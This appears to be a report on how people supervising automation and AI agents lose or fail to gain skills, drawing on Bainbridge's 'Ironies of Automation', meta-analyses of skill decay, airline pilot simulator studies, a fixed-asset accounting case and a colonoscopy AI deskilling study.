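# Keeping human operators skilled when AI does the work: practice, simulation and exercises

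## Why people still need skills that automation no longer exercises

When an organisation automates a task, it usually keeps people responsible for it. Pilots supervise autopilots, plant operators watch control systems, and programmers approve code written by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). These people must be able to do the work when the machine gets it wrong or stops, but the machine now does the work that used to keep them in practice. Engineers and psychologists have worried about this since at least the early 1980s, at first in process plants and aircraft cockpits. This report uses "operator" to mean anyone responsible for a task that an automated system now mostly performs, including pilots, clinicians, engineers and accountants.

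On an imaginary software team, AI agents write most of the code, and a separate AI service checks each change for bugs and security holes before it joins the shared codebase. The engineers say what they want built, look over the result and approve it. One day the checking service goes down while thirty changes are waiting, including one that repairs a fault stopping some customers from paying. An engineer has to read that change, decide whether it is safe, and rewrite it if it isn't. She used to do this several times a day but hasn't done it since the spring.

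This invented team works in a way that real teams do. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed code changes before they are merged. It also quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months.

### The work that stays with people

That Tuesday morning, the engineer does all three of the jobs that people keep. She checks output, takes over when a system fails, and handles cases outside the system's competence, which here might be a payment fault caused by an odd arrangement with one bank that was never recorded where an agent could read it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists much the same reasons for an engineer to step in, namely that the code is wrong, the request falls outside what the model has seen, or the assistant is unavailable.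 It describes the same division of labour well outside software, where a remote specialist guides a Waymo driverless car on an ambiguous road and a radiologist rules on what an algorithm has flagged.

All three jobs depend on unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the automated aid switched off. This is least obvious for checking, which a second AI might be able to do instead. Anthropic tested roughly that idea on its own history and estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. That would have been a real improvement, since the engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, but the other two thirds or so would still have got past the reviewer.

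### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why these jobs go badly. It covers process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving operators whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them, and they include handling abnormal conditions.

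An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may perform like the novice. He has to wait for feedback after each action, and when a reading looks odd he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his last move. When he has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the situation demands more skill than usual. Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* quotes the psychologist James Reason, who wrote in 1990 that operators lose their skill "in precisely those activities that justify their marginalised existence."

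Bainbridge makes a similar argument about knowledge. To diagnose a fault nobody has seen before, an operator must understand the process well enough to invent a new strategy. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build this sort of knowledge only by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises mostly doesn't stick. The people who monitored the automated plants of her day had run plants by hand, and the systems were "riding on their skills". She therefore worries that their successors will lack those skills, though she offers no data. Macroresilience adds that the damage is hard to undo, because an organisation that goes back to its older, more manual tools hands them to people who have never worked with them.

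Besides skill and knowledge, an operator needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would sometimes come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over at once doesn't have that time, so even a highly skilled one acts on very little information.

Bainbridge thinks it is close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated system effectively. Laboratory work on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't help, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, because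 the organisation installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place, it's unclear why anyone should trust it here.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. This is an argument drawn from other people's studies, several of them small, rather than a measured result, and later work in cockpits has tested the claim about fading skill. Bainbridge also limits the argument, saying that where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to do it automatically. This limit matters a good deal for software. Twenty-nine of the thirty changes on that Tuesday can probably wait until the checking service comes back,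 and the team needs no special skill to wait. The argument does apply to the payment fix, which can't wait, as it does to an aircraft in the air.

### One failed takeover, four possible causes

Suppose the engineer merges the repair and payments stop altogether. She takes over from the agents, but an hour later she still hasn't restored the service. Whether she needs more training, as her manager first thinks, depends on why she failed, and there are at least four possible explanations.

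An operator may once have been able to trace a fault through the logs but no longer can. Losing a skill through disuse is called deskilling. Its measurable side is skill decay, the drop in performance after a period without practice. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, cites doctors who, after routinely using AI in colonoscopies, found fewer precancerous growths without it than before. The remedy is to do the work by hand regularly, perhaps under a practice minimum, a rule that a person must do the task manually a set number of times or hours in a given period.

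If an operator joined the company last year and agents have traced every fault since, she has never learned to trace faults herself. This is never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because automation did the work that would have taught it. Singh and colleagues give the example of programmers who learned a new library with AI help and were then worse at reading and debugging code unaided. An operator in this position needs teaching from the beginning, not a refresher course. She also needs exercises to replace the easy jobs that used to train juniors. One possible source is synthetic practice, in which people do simulated tasks to build skill rather than to produce output.

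A third possibility is that she could have found the fault but didn't look for it. A diagnostic agent was still running and reported that the database was at fault, and she spent the hour investigating it. This would be automation bias, which means following an aid's wrong advice or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Extra practice at tracing faults would do little to prevent this. A rule that she write down her own diagnosis before reading the agent's might help; Singh and colleagues list protocols of this kind among the ways institutions keep workers engaged. Her employer can also test for the problem by planting known faults, called seeded errors, in otherwise verified work and checking whether people detect them.

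Finally, she may be as skilled as ever and properly suspicious of the diagnostic agent but still be lost, because agents have merged forty changes since Friday and she doesn't know which ones affect payments. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people have difficulty taking over because they haven't followed the current situation, even if their skills are intact. One Anthropic employee describes something similar on days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The remedy is information and time, such as a readable record of what the agents changed or a briefing at the start of a shift, the equivalent of Bainbridge's half hour in the control room.

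Her manager can separate these explanations to some extent by giving her a similar fault the following week, with a full briefing and no diagnostic agent. If she finds it, her skill was fine, and the trouble on Tuesday was automation bias or being out of the loop. If she doesn't, the manager can check old incident records to see whether she ever could. In practice the causes mix, since a person whose skill has faded is less able to recognize a wrong suggestion. But a training course after every failed takeover would address at most two of the four causes.

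Transfer of training is the psychological term for how much practice in one setting, such as a simulator, improves performance in another, such as real work. It depends partly on fidelity, meaning how closely a simulation reproduces the features of the real task that matter for learning. Bainbridge thought the fidelity needed varied with the skill. In her view, operators could learn the basic behaviour of a process on a very primitive simulator but needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

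### How much work people now hand over

The best-known figures on how much code AI writes come from companies that sell the AI. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generated about 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn (quoted in Hindustan Times, *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the 2024 share at 25%. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025.

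Elsewhere the shares of AI-written code look lower, though nobody has measured them the same way. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that put the share at about 29% of Python functions in the United States, based on code on GitHub. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that respondents to a survey by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, but cautions that the share across the industry remains unmeasured. Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026) reports that by October Pichai was saying the statistic had lost its relevance and that Google now follows productivity and quality, which, like the shares of AI-written code, do not measure how well people perform unaided.

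The need for human skill depends partly on how often people still have to step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, looks at tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents and that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier sorted the tasks, and an intervention could range from a rescue to a short clarification, so the figure is little guide to how much skill each one took.

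Bainbridge conceded that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets plenty of experience controlling the process as part of normal work. Researchers who interrupt half of their long agent tasks also get some kind of experience. How much practice a person gets depends on the number of tasks as well as the rate of intervention. Someone who supervises two long tasks a week and steps into half of them intervenes once, while someone who supervises twenty and steps into a tenth intervenes twice. OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, so the number of tasks may partly make up for a low rate of intervention.

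There are two reasons to doubt that steering an agent will keep engineers' skills in practice for long. Steering exercises judgement about goals and results more than the ability to write or debug code by hand, which the engineer needs on that Tuesday. Engineers are also intervening less often. Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task has fallen steadily for a year. OpenAI describes teams whose office hours for troubleshooting experiments have drawn fewer people in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. This is good for productivity, but it gives newcomers fewer chances to watch an experienced colleague find a fault.

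### A model withdrawn without notice

An AI service can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government, which had learned of a method for getting around Fable 5's safeguards, placed export controls on it and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

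This was a mild test of human fallback. Customers had had three days to come to depend on the model, and FreeAcademy's *Claude Fable 5 Suspended* reported that the everyday Claude service was still working, so most teams could presumably switch to an older model. The test would be harder if a company had built its work around the model for a year, or if the order covered a whole provider. A team whose writing agents and checking agents run on the same model would then lose both at once and have to rely on its skill reserve, the unaided ability an organisation holds for times when its automated system is unavailable or wrong. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, lists the possibility that the government could switch Anthropic's models off again as a risk to the company's planned share listing. Anthropic's customers also face the risk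 of another shutdown, and a supplier's record of technical reliability would not have warned them of it.

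## Which skills fade without practice, and how fast

How well a team would cope with a shutdown like the one in June depends partly on how long its members have gone without doing the work themselves, what kind of work it is, and how well they once knew it. Bainbridge expected both physical skill and knowledge to suffer from disuse. Researchers have since pooled hundreds of experiments on forgetting, and a few have tested working airline pilots in simulators with the automation switched off. The results mostly support this expectation, but pilots seem to keep their physical skill at the controls for a long time and have more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and what comes next.

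### Measuring what people forget

In a typical experiment on skill decay, researchers train people until they can do a task, test them straight away, send them off for days or months without practice, and test them again. Anyone who wants to combine an experiment on typing with one on assembling machine guns needs a common unit. The usual one is the effect size, written d:

d = (average score after the gap − average score right after training) ÷ standard deviation

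The standard deviation measures how much people's scores differ, so a d of −1 means the average score has dropped by one standard deviation.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 such comparisons, covering 8,719 participants, and found an average d of −0.95. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a drop of that size would move the average trainee from the middle of a group of 100 people who have just finished training to about 17th from the bottom.

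Arthur and colleagues' figure of −1.4 implies that about 92% of freshly trained people would outscore the average participant who had gone more than a year without practice. They misread it as meaning that this participant performed at less than 92% of the earlier level, which sounds like a small loss. The figure also slightly overstates the loss, since their detailed results give −1.27 for gaps of more than a year, from only three comparisons.

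*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the analysis on studies from 1998 or earlier but kept only procedural skills. These are learned actions with a physical output, such as typing or inserting a breathing tube, so reciting the steps aloud would not count. The table compares the two sets of results, with the number of comparisons behind each value in brackets.

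| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues: all tasks | Tatel: physical procedures, scored for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | −1.01 (89), same-day tests excluded | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
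| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Neither column falls smoothly, because each row contains different experiments on different tasks, and nobody followed one group of people across all the intervals. The −0.65 for gaps of one to three months therefore doesn't mean that people recover a skill by going longer without practice. The columns differ most in the first week, when the broader set of tasks shows a large loss and the physical procedures show almost none. One plausible reason is that the broader set included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which Tatel left out. Past six months, both columns show a loss of at least one standard deviation, though from few comparisons.

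*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the version of this project published in Psychological Bulletin, draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It treats time as continuous instead of grouping it into intervals, so it can estimate how much skill people lose each month. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers measured accuracy, and by 0.06 when they measured speed or a mixture of speed and accuracy. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures. On those averages, someone who improved from 40% to 80% correct answers during a course would be back at 60% within about seven months.

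The newer work supports the findings of Arthur and colleagues that longer gaps bring larger losses and that accuracy suffers more than speed. But the difference between accuracy and speed is much smaller than it looked in 1998, when the averages were −1.00 for accuracy and −0.32 for speed. Comparing the two is complicated because a person who returns to a task after a year can slow down to avoid mistakes, or hurry and make more of them. A score on one measure alone may therefore reflect a choice of pace as well as a loss of skill.

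A third synthesis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covers 111 effects from research relevant to workplace training. It gives a milder average of −0.38, which would put the average trainee at about the 35th percentile. Losses for gaps longer than a day ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. Tatel points out that the synthesis had no comparisons beyond 180 days.

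All of these syntheses rely heavily on short experiments. Laboratory studies made up 88% of the comparisons Arthur and colleagues analysed. Even in Tatel's much larger collection, 44% of the gaps lasted less than a week and only 14 of 493 lasted more than a year. An engineer who last debugged a payment system by hand eighteen months ago has gone without practice for much longer than most researchers have studied. A manager could reasonably conclude that six months is a long time to leave a newly learned skill unused, but the evidence doesn't show that everyone's skill halves after a fixed period.

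### Mental work and physical work

Arthur and colleagues compared physical tasks, which require strength, endurance or coordination, with cognitive tasks, which require problem solving and decisions. Performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive tasks. In a group of 100 trainees, these losses would move an average trainee from the middle to about 23rd from the bottom on physical tasks and about 13th on cognitive tasks.

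Arthur and colleagues reached this result after excluding studies in which participants rehearsed the task in their heads during the gap, because they counted mental rehearsal as practice. Earlier research had found that such rehearsal helps people retain cognitive tasks more than physical ones. An accountant can work through a calculation in her head while the software does it, and a pilot can predict the next turn before the computer makes it. In principle, then, mental skills fade faster but are easier to maintain without equipment. The evidence from cockpits is not very encouraging about whether operators actually rehearse this way.

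The evidence for other distinctions between tasks is less consistent. Older reviews concluded that people retain continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target, better than fixed sequences, such as a preflight check. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, with averages of −1.04 for continuous tasks and −0.71 for fixed sequences. They suspected that this result was an accident of their sample, because most of the continuous tasks in it were also cognitive. The later synthesis of workplace training matched the older pattern. Arthur and colleagues' averages also combine results from gaps of every length, because there were too few studies to split them by both task and time.

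The largest contrast was between test conditions. When researchers tested people in the same place and way as they had trained them, the average loss was −0.94. When they changed something, it was −2.07. Only four comparisons involved a change, so the size of the gap is unreliable. The direction makes sense, though, because the surroundings in which someone learned a task help them remember how to do it. An engineer who learned to find faults with one set of tools may do worse than her record suggests if she has to use a different set during an outage.

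### Practice beyond the first success, and learning again

Most training stops soon after the trainee gets the task right. Overlearning means practicing past that point. If someone needs ten attempts to assemble a machine gun without an error, another five would be 50% overlearning. Researchers have long expected the extra attempts to slow forgetting. Tatel cites a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues that found a moderate benefit (effect size 0.63).

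Arthur and colleagues found hardly any benefit from overlearning, but only 30 of their 178 comparisons reported how much of it took place, and the amounts varied little. They also question whether overlearning is distinct from ordinary learning. People keep getting faster and more fluent long after their first error-free attempt, so practice beyond that point may just be more learning. Tatel makes a related argument using a standard account of skill learning, in which learners first work out the rules, then apply them with fewer and fewer errors, and finally perform the task with little conscious effort. Few trainees reach the last stage before the course ends. Soldiers who strip a rifle over and over are an exception, and airline pilots probably are too in their handling of the controls.

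A test at the end of a course can fail to show how long the skill will last. Arthur and colleagues describe work Bahrick published in 1979, in which people with earlier experience of the material retained it better than others who had the same score at the end of training. By the same reasoning, if a veteran programmer and a recent graduate pass the same exercise today and then write no code for a year, the veteran may retain much more skill.

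In the oldest experiments on the subject, as Tatel summarises them, people who returned to a skill after years away usually couldn't match their old performance on their first attempts, but they needed less time to recover it than they had needed to learn it. In the early twentieth century, a psychologist named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained over 11 days. He also had two people practise juggling for 42 days and tested one of them again after six years. Another researcher, Hill, learned to type over five months and retested himself 25 years later, and again after 50 years, when he was past 80.

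Relearning is quicker because a memory too weak for someone to produce the right action unprompted can still be strong enough for her to retain a correction after seeing it once. Researchers disagree about whether the first attempt is poor because the memory of the movement fades with disuse or because skills learned since then interfere, in which case a few attempts are enough to recover the right one. Either way, the returning learner can skip much of the slow early stage because she already knows what the task involves and roughly what a good performance feels like.

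This quick recovery also makes decay harder to measure. In a long tracking task, for example, a person may relearn during the test and appear to have forgotten little. Quick recovery isn't universal, either. Tatel cites a 1999 study of military tasks, including operating the gunner's position in a tank, in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore what soldiers had lost. Fast relearning also helps only when there is time for it. A team that loses its AI provider for three weeks can use the first few days to get back into practice, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects on the approach has only one attempt.

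### Sixteen pilots without the automation

Unlike the participants in most of these experiments, pilots learned their skills thoroughly, often decades ago, and still spend hundreds of hours a year in the cockpit, though a machine does most of the flying. They may not forget at the same rate as someone who has stopped altogether.

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures and awareness of the aircraft's position had deteriorated. Starting from this result, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, investigated whether pilots who supervise automation lose the same skills and keep the same ones.

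Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a full simulator into Memphis, an airport that was new to most of them. A copilot working with the experimenters carried out routine tasks on request but never pointed out a problem or suggested a solution. To test hand control, the pilots flew first with the autopilot on, then by hand while following the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and finally by hand on raw data, using only the basic instruments. An error meant being more than 10 knots off the assigned speed, more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

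| What pilots missed | Autopilot on | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 (8%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 (2%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Final approach: sideways guidance | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Final approach: vertical guidance | not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 (13%) |
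| Final approach: speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| Final approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Abandoned landing: course | not flown | 1 of 16 (6%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Abandoned landing: speed | not flown | 2 of 32 (6%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Abandoned landing: altitude | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |

Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised on raw data, yet most of the group's error rates were low. Neither the level of automation nor recent practice made a statistically significant difference on the arrival and the final approach. The exception came in the busy few minutes when pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away. There, the published results show 12 missed speeds out of 32 on raw data and 2 with the flight director, although the paper's text reverses the two conditions. Casner and colleagues conclude that hand control was rusty but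 largely intact. They add that steering by the flight director, which 11 of the pilots did at least sometimes, probably isn't enough to keep instrument-scanning skills sharp.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which stores the route, follows the aircraft along it and shows its position on a map. Without it, they had to steer by radio beacons and a paper chart, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the beacon, and 15 could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. They had more trouble with the steps that followed. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart and said it aloud but never descended to it. Seven misjudged where to give up the landing by two nautical miles or more. Three went below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading as they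 climbed away. One pilot completed the exercise without an error.

Casner and colleagues also gave each pilot three instrument faults, after secretly switching off the system that would have announced them. With a single exception, the pilots all remarked on every fault, but they were less good at working out what was wrong. When an altimeter lagged, 11 of the 16 pilots checked it against another one, and the five who didn't all strayed from their altitude. Only nine diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. The third fault was a blockage that made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen pilots identified the problem, but fifteen also flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

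Pilots may not watch closely while a computer navigates, so these results don't settle whether watching can substitute for navigating. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. They were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% with the flight director and 7% on raw data. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes this as disappointing because the designers of cockpit automation meant to free pilots to think about and plan the next part of the flight.

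Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, but they controlled the aircraft by hand no worse than the others. The correlation with navigation errors was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences between pilots in these errors. The correlation with the number of stall warnings was stronger, at 0.76. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually let their thoughts drift while the automation flies stop following the route, and so lose practice at following it.

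That explanation is sensible, but a sample of 16 pilots is too small to establish it. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.56 in a group this small is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause could also be simpler. A pilot who tends to daydream may navigate badly because she is daydreaming in the simulator, or because she never paid much attention to navigation. Nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks twenty years earlier, so their errors are evidence of poor unaided performance but only indirect evidence of decay. Manual errors also weren't always less common than cognitive ones. Pilots flying on raw data after abandoning a landing missed 38% of their target speeds, which matches the 38% of pilots who flew the wrong heading. The errors differed more in how serious they were, since being a little over 10 knots off the target speed is usually a smaller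 problem than failing to make a descent.

### Why another group of pilots looked worse

Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about manual control the same year in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. They tested 57 Airbus pilots from a major European airline, in two groups chosen to contrast. The 27 captains flew long-haul routes and averaged 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. They had left flight school almost 25 years before. The 30 first officers flew short-haul routes and had a fifth of the hours but 16.6 recent landings. They had left flight school less than five years before.

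Each pilot flew a 45-minute approach to Munich at the end of a simulated overnight duty. After they abandoned a first attempt, a planned autopilot failure forced them to land by hand using raw instrument data. An instrument landing system marks the correct path to the runway with beams, and the cockpit display shows deviations from it in dots. Licensing rules allow a deviation of one dot. Seven of the 27 captains (26%) exceeded this limit at some point, compared with two of the 30 first officers (7%). The captains' overall error was also more than twice the first officers', both sideways and vertically.

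The captains had more flying hours but no clear advantage, which suggests that total hours are not what keeps a pilot's manual skills in practice. Haslbeck and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to everyday practice. They cite a 2009 analysis by Ebbatson, which found that manual flying in the few weeks before a test influenced performance more than total career hours. Haslbeck and colleagues also describe a 1995 simulator study by Veillette, in which pilots used to automated aircraft strayed further from the ideal path than pilots used to conventional ones.

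The comparison between captains and first officers can't isolate the effect of practice, however. The captains were 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Their last two simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers' had included manual flying. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that practice is confounded with age and experience, though they cite other research that found no strong decline in experienced pilots' landing skills over time. Ebbatson's result is useful partly because it concerns recent flying directly, without comparing two such different groups.

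Casner and colleagues reported that pilots' hand-flying skill was largely intact, while Haslbeck and colleagues found it alarmingly degraded. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compared it with. Casner's team compared pilots' hand control with the same pilots' navigation, which was worse. Haslbeck's team found that pilots with little recent practice did worse than pilots with a lot of it. Both findings can be true if hand control fades slowly.

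The two studies also defined errors differently. Casner and colleagues recorded an error on the final approach only when the needle reached the end of its scale, which is typically two dots or more. Haslbeck and colleagues set the threshold at one dot and also measured smaller deviations. A pilot who strayed a dot and a half off the path would therefore have failed only the second test. Even by the looser standard, two of Casner's 16 pilots lost the vertical guidance on raw data. With groups this small, the difference between two in 16 and seven in 27 is not large enough to show that the pilots themselves differed.

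How the researchers chose their pilots probably matters too. Casner's pilots were volunteers, and pilots who doubt their own flying may be less likely to volunteer for a test of it. The airline in Haslbeck's study picked pilots at random and put the test on their work schedule, except for two volunteers who replaced sick captains. Asking pilots how good they are doesn't solve the problem, since a 2008 study by Gillen, described by Haslbeck and colleagues, found that pilots rated their manual flying higher than their simulator performance warranted.

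The cockpit studies suggest that most experienced pilots could still keep an airliner roughly where it should be without automation, but that those who rarely fly by hand are less precise, and that a worrying number lose track of the procedure. An airline that checked only how smoothly its pilots handle the controls would miss the errors that Casner and colleagues found most serious.

### Accountants without their software

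Accounting involves no manual control like flying an aircraft, so nearly all of its skill is the kind that gave Casner's pilots trouble. Rinta-Kahila, in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, describes a company that provided fixed-asset accounting to its clients. Fixed-asset accountants record the buildings, vehicles and machines a business owns and spread the cost of each over the years it is used. A van bought for $30,000 might lose $6,000 a year in the business's own books and follow a different schedule for tax. Each calculation is simple, but there may be thousands, and someone has to know which rule applies to which asset.

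For years, software had tracked depreciation and produced the reports. It followed fixed rules, with no machine learning, and worked almost flawlessly. When the company stopped using it, the accountants could no longer do the work. The company learned this only when a client noticed errors in reports the team had prepared by hand. Nobody on the team knew enough to correct them, so the company had to pay the software's supplier to do it. The accountants eventually relearned the job.

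Rinta-Kahila, who led the research, blames complacency more than the passage of time. Because the software was so reliable, the accountants stopped following what it did and stopped checking the reports that went out. They resembled the pilots who let their minds wander while the computer navigated, but the accountants' inattention lasted for years, without the probes the pilots received every two minutes. The manager still thought the software had been well worth having, and felt his team had been caught off guard.

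The accountants had also stopped keeping up with tax legislation, because the supplier did that for them. This is different from forgetting, and the laboratory experiments don't capture it, because the task is the same in both tests. An accountant who perfectly remembered the rules from five years ago would still have got some of the reports wrong. Relearning may also be slower, because part of the material is new. Software engineers face the same problem. When agents write the code, an engineer's knowledge of how the payment system works becomes less accurate with every change she approves without reading closely, even if she could still easily debug last year's version.

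A single company can't show how common this is, and nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived. Some may have joined later and never learned to do the work by hand, which would be never-skilling rather than deskilling. Still, the case usefully complements the simulator studies, where the pilots knew they were being tested. The accountants failed during ordinary work and sent their reports to a client without realising anything was wrong.

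## What studies of AI assistance show about lost and unlearned skills

Researchers can separate deskilling from never-skilling in studies of AI assistance, which they couldn't do in the accounting case. They measure how well experienced people work without the aid before and after it is introduced, to see whether those people lose a skill. Comparing newcomers who learned with and without AI shows whether those who used it failed to gain the skill.

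Most of the evidence on experienced people comes from colonoscopy, where one widely reported study found a decline and two later ones didn't. The evidence on learners is stronger because researchers could randomly assign the AI, but most of it covers very short periods.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while inspecting the lining, mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. An AI detection tool marks anything on the screen that looks like a polyp, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

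Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in November and December 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. As part of a randomised trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared ordinary colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

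Without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, though its true size could be fairly small or very large. The rate fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors.

The random assignment doesn't help much with the main result, because it determined which days had AI, while the main result compares one period with the next. No similar group of doctors went without the tool throughout, so anything else that changed at these centres that winter could also have caused the drop. There are at least three possible explanations: the doctors lost some of their ability to spot adenomas, they kept the ability but searched less carefully, or their patients had fewer adenomas to find.

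### Lost skill, less effort or different patients

Lost ability is the hardest of the three explanations to believe. The doctors kept practising without AI, doing 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) counted in the second period that way. Even new trainees who stop practising altogether keep more than half of their gains for three months, on average, so it would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience lost a fifth of their detection rate in that time while still doing about half of their colonoscopies without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, and suggested that the doctors may simply have changed their habits.

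Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that people who get used to decision support become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. They told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior." They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on, and a breast-screening study in which readers found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

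In both experiments, people had help or expected to get it. The Polish doctors could see that the tool was off, so they would have had to carry over a habit of less careful searching from their procedures with AI. This is possible, but the study did not directly measure how carefully anyone searched. The most useful measure would have been withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, calls its absence an important gap because a shorter inspection could by itself lower the detection rate.

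Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more charitable version of the effort explanation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal that published the study. They propose that doctors shifted their attention to other tasks, such as exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see or judging which growths matter. If so, the rate of serious findings should have held up. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was similar, at 0.062 before exposure to AI and 0.063 after, but such growths are rare, and the confidence interval allows for a change of almost half in either direction.

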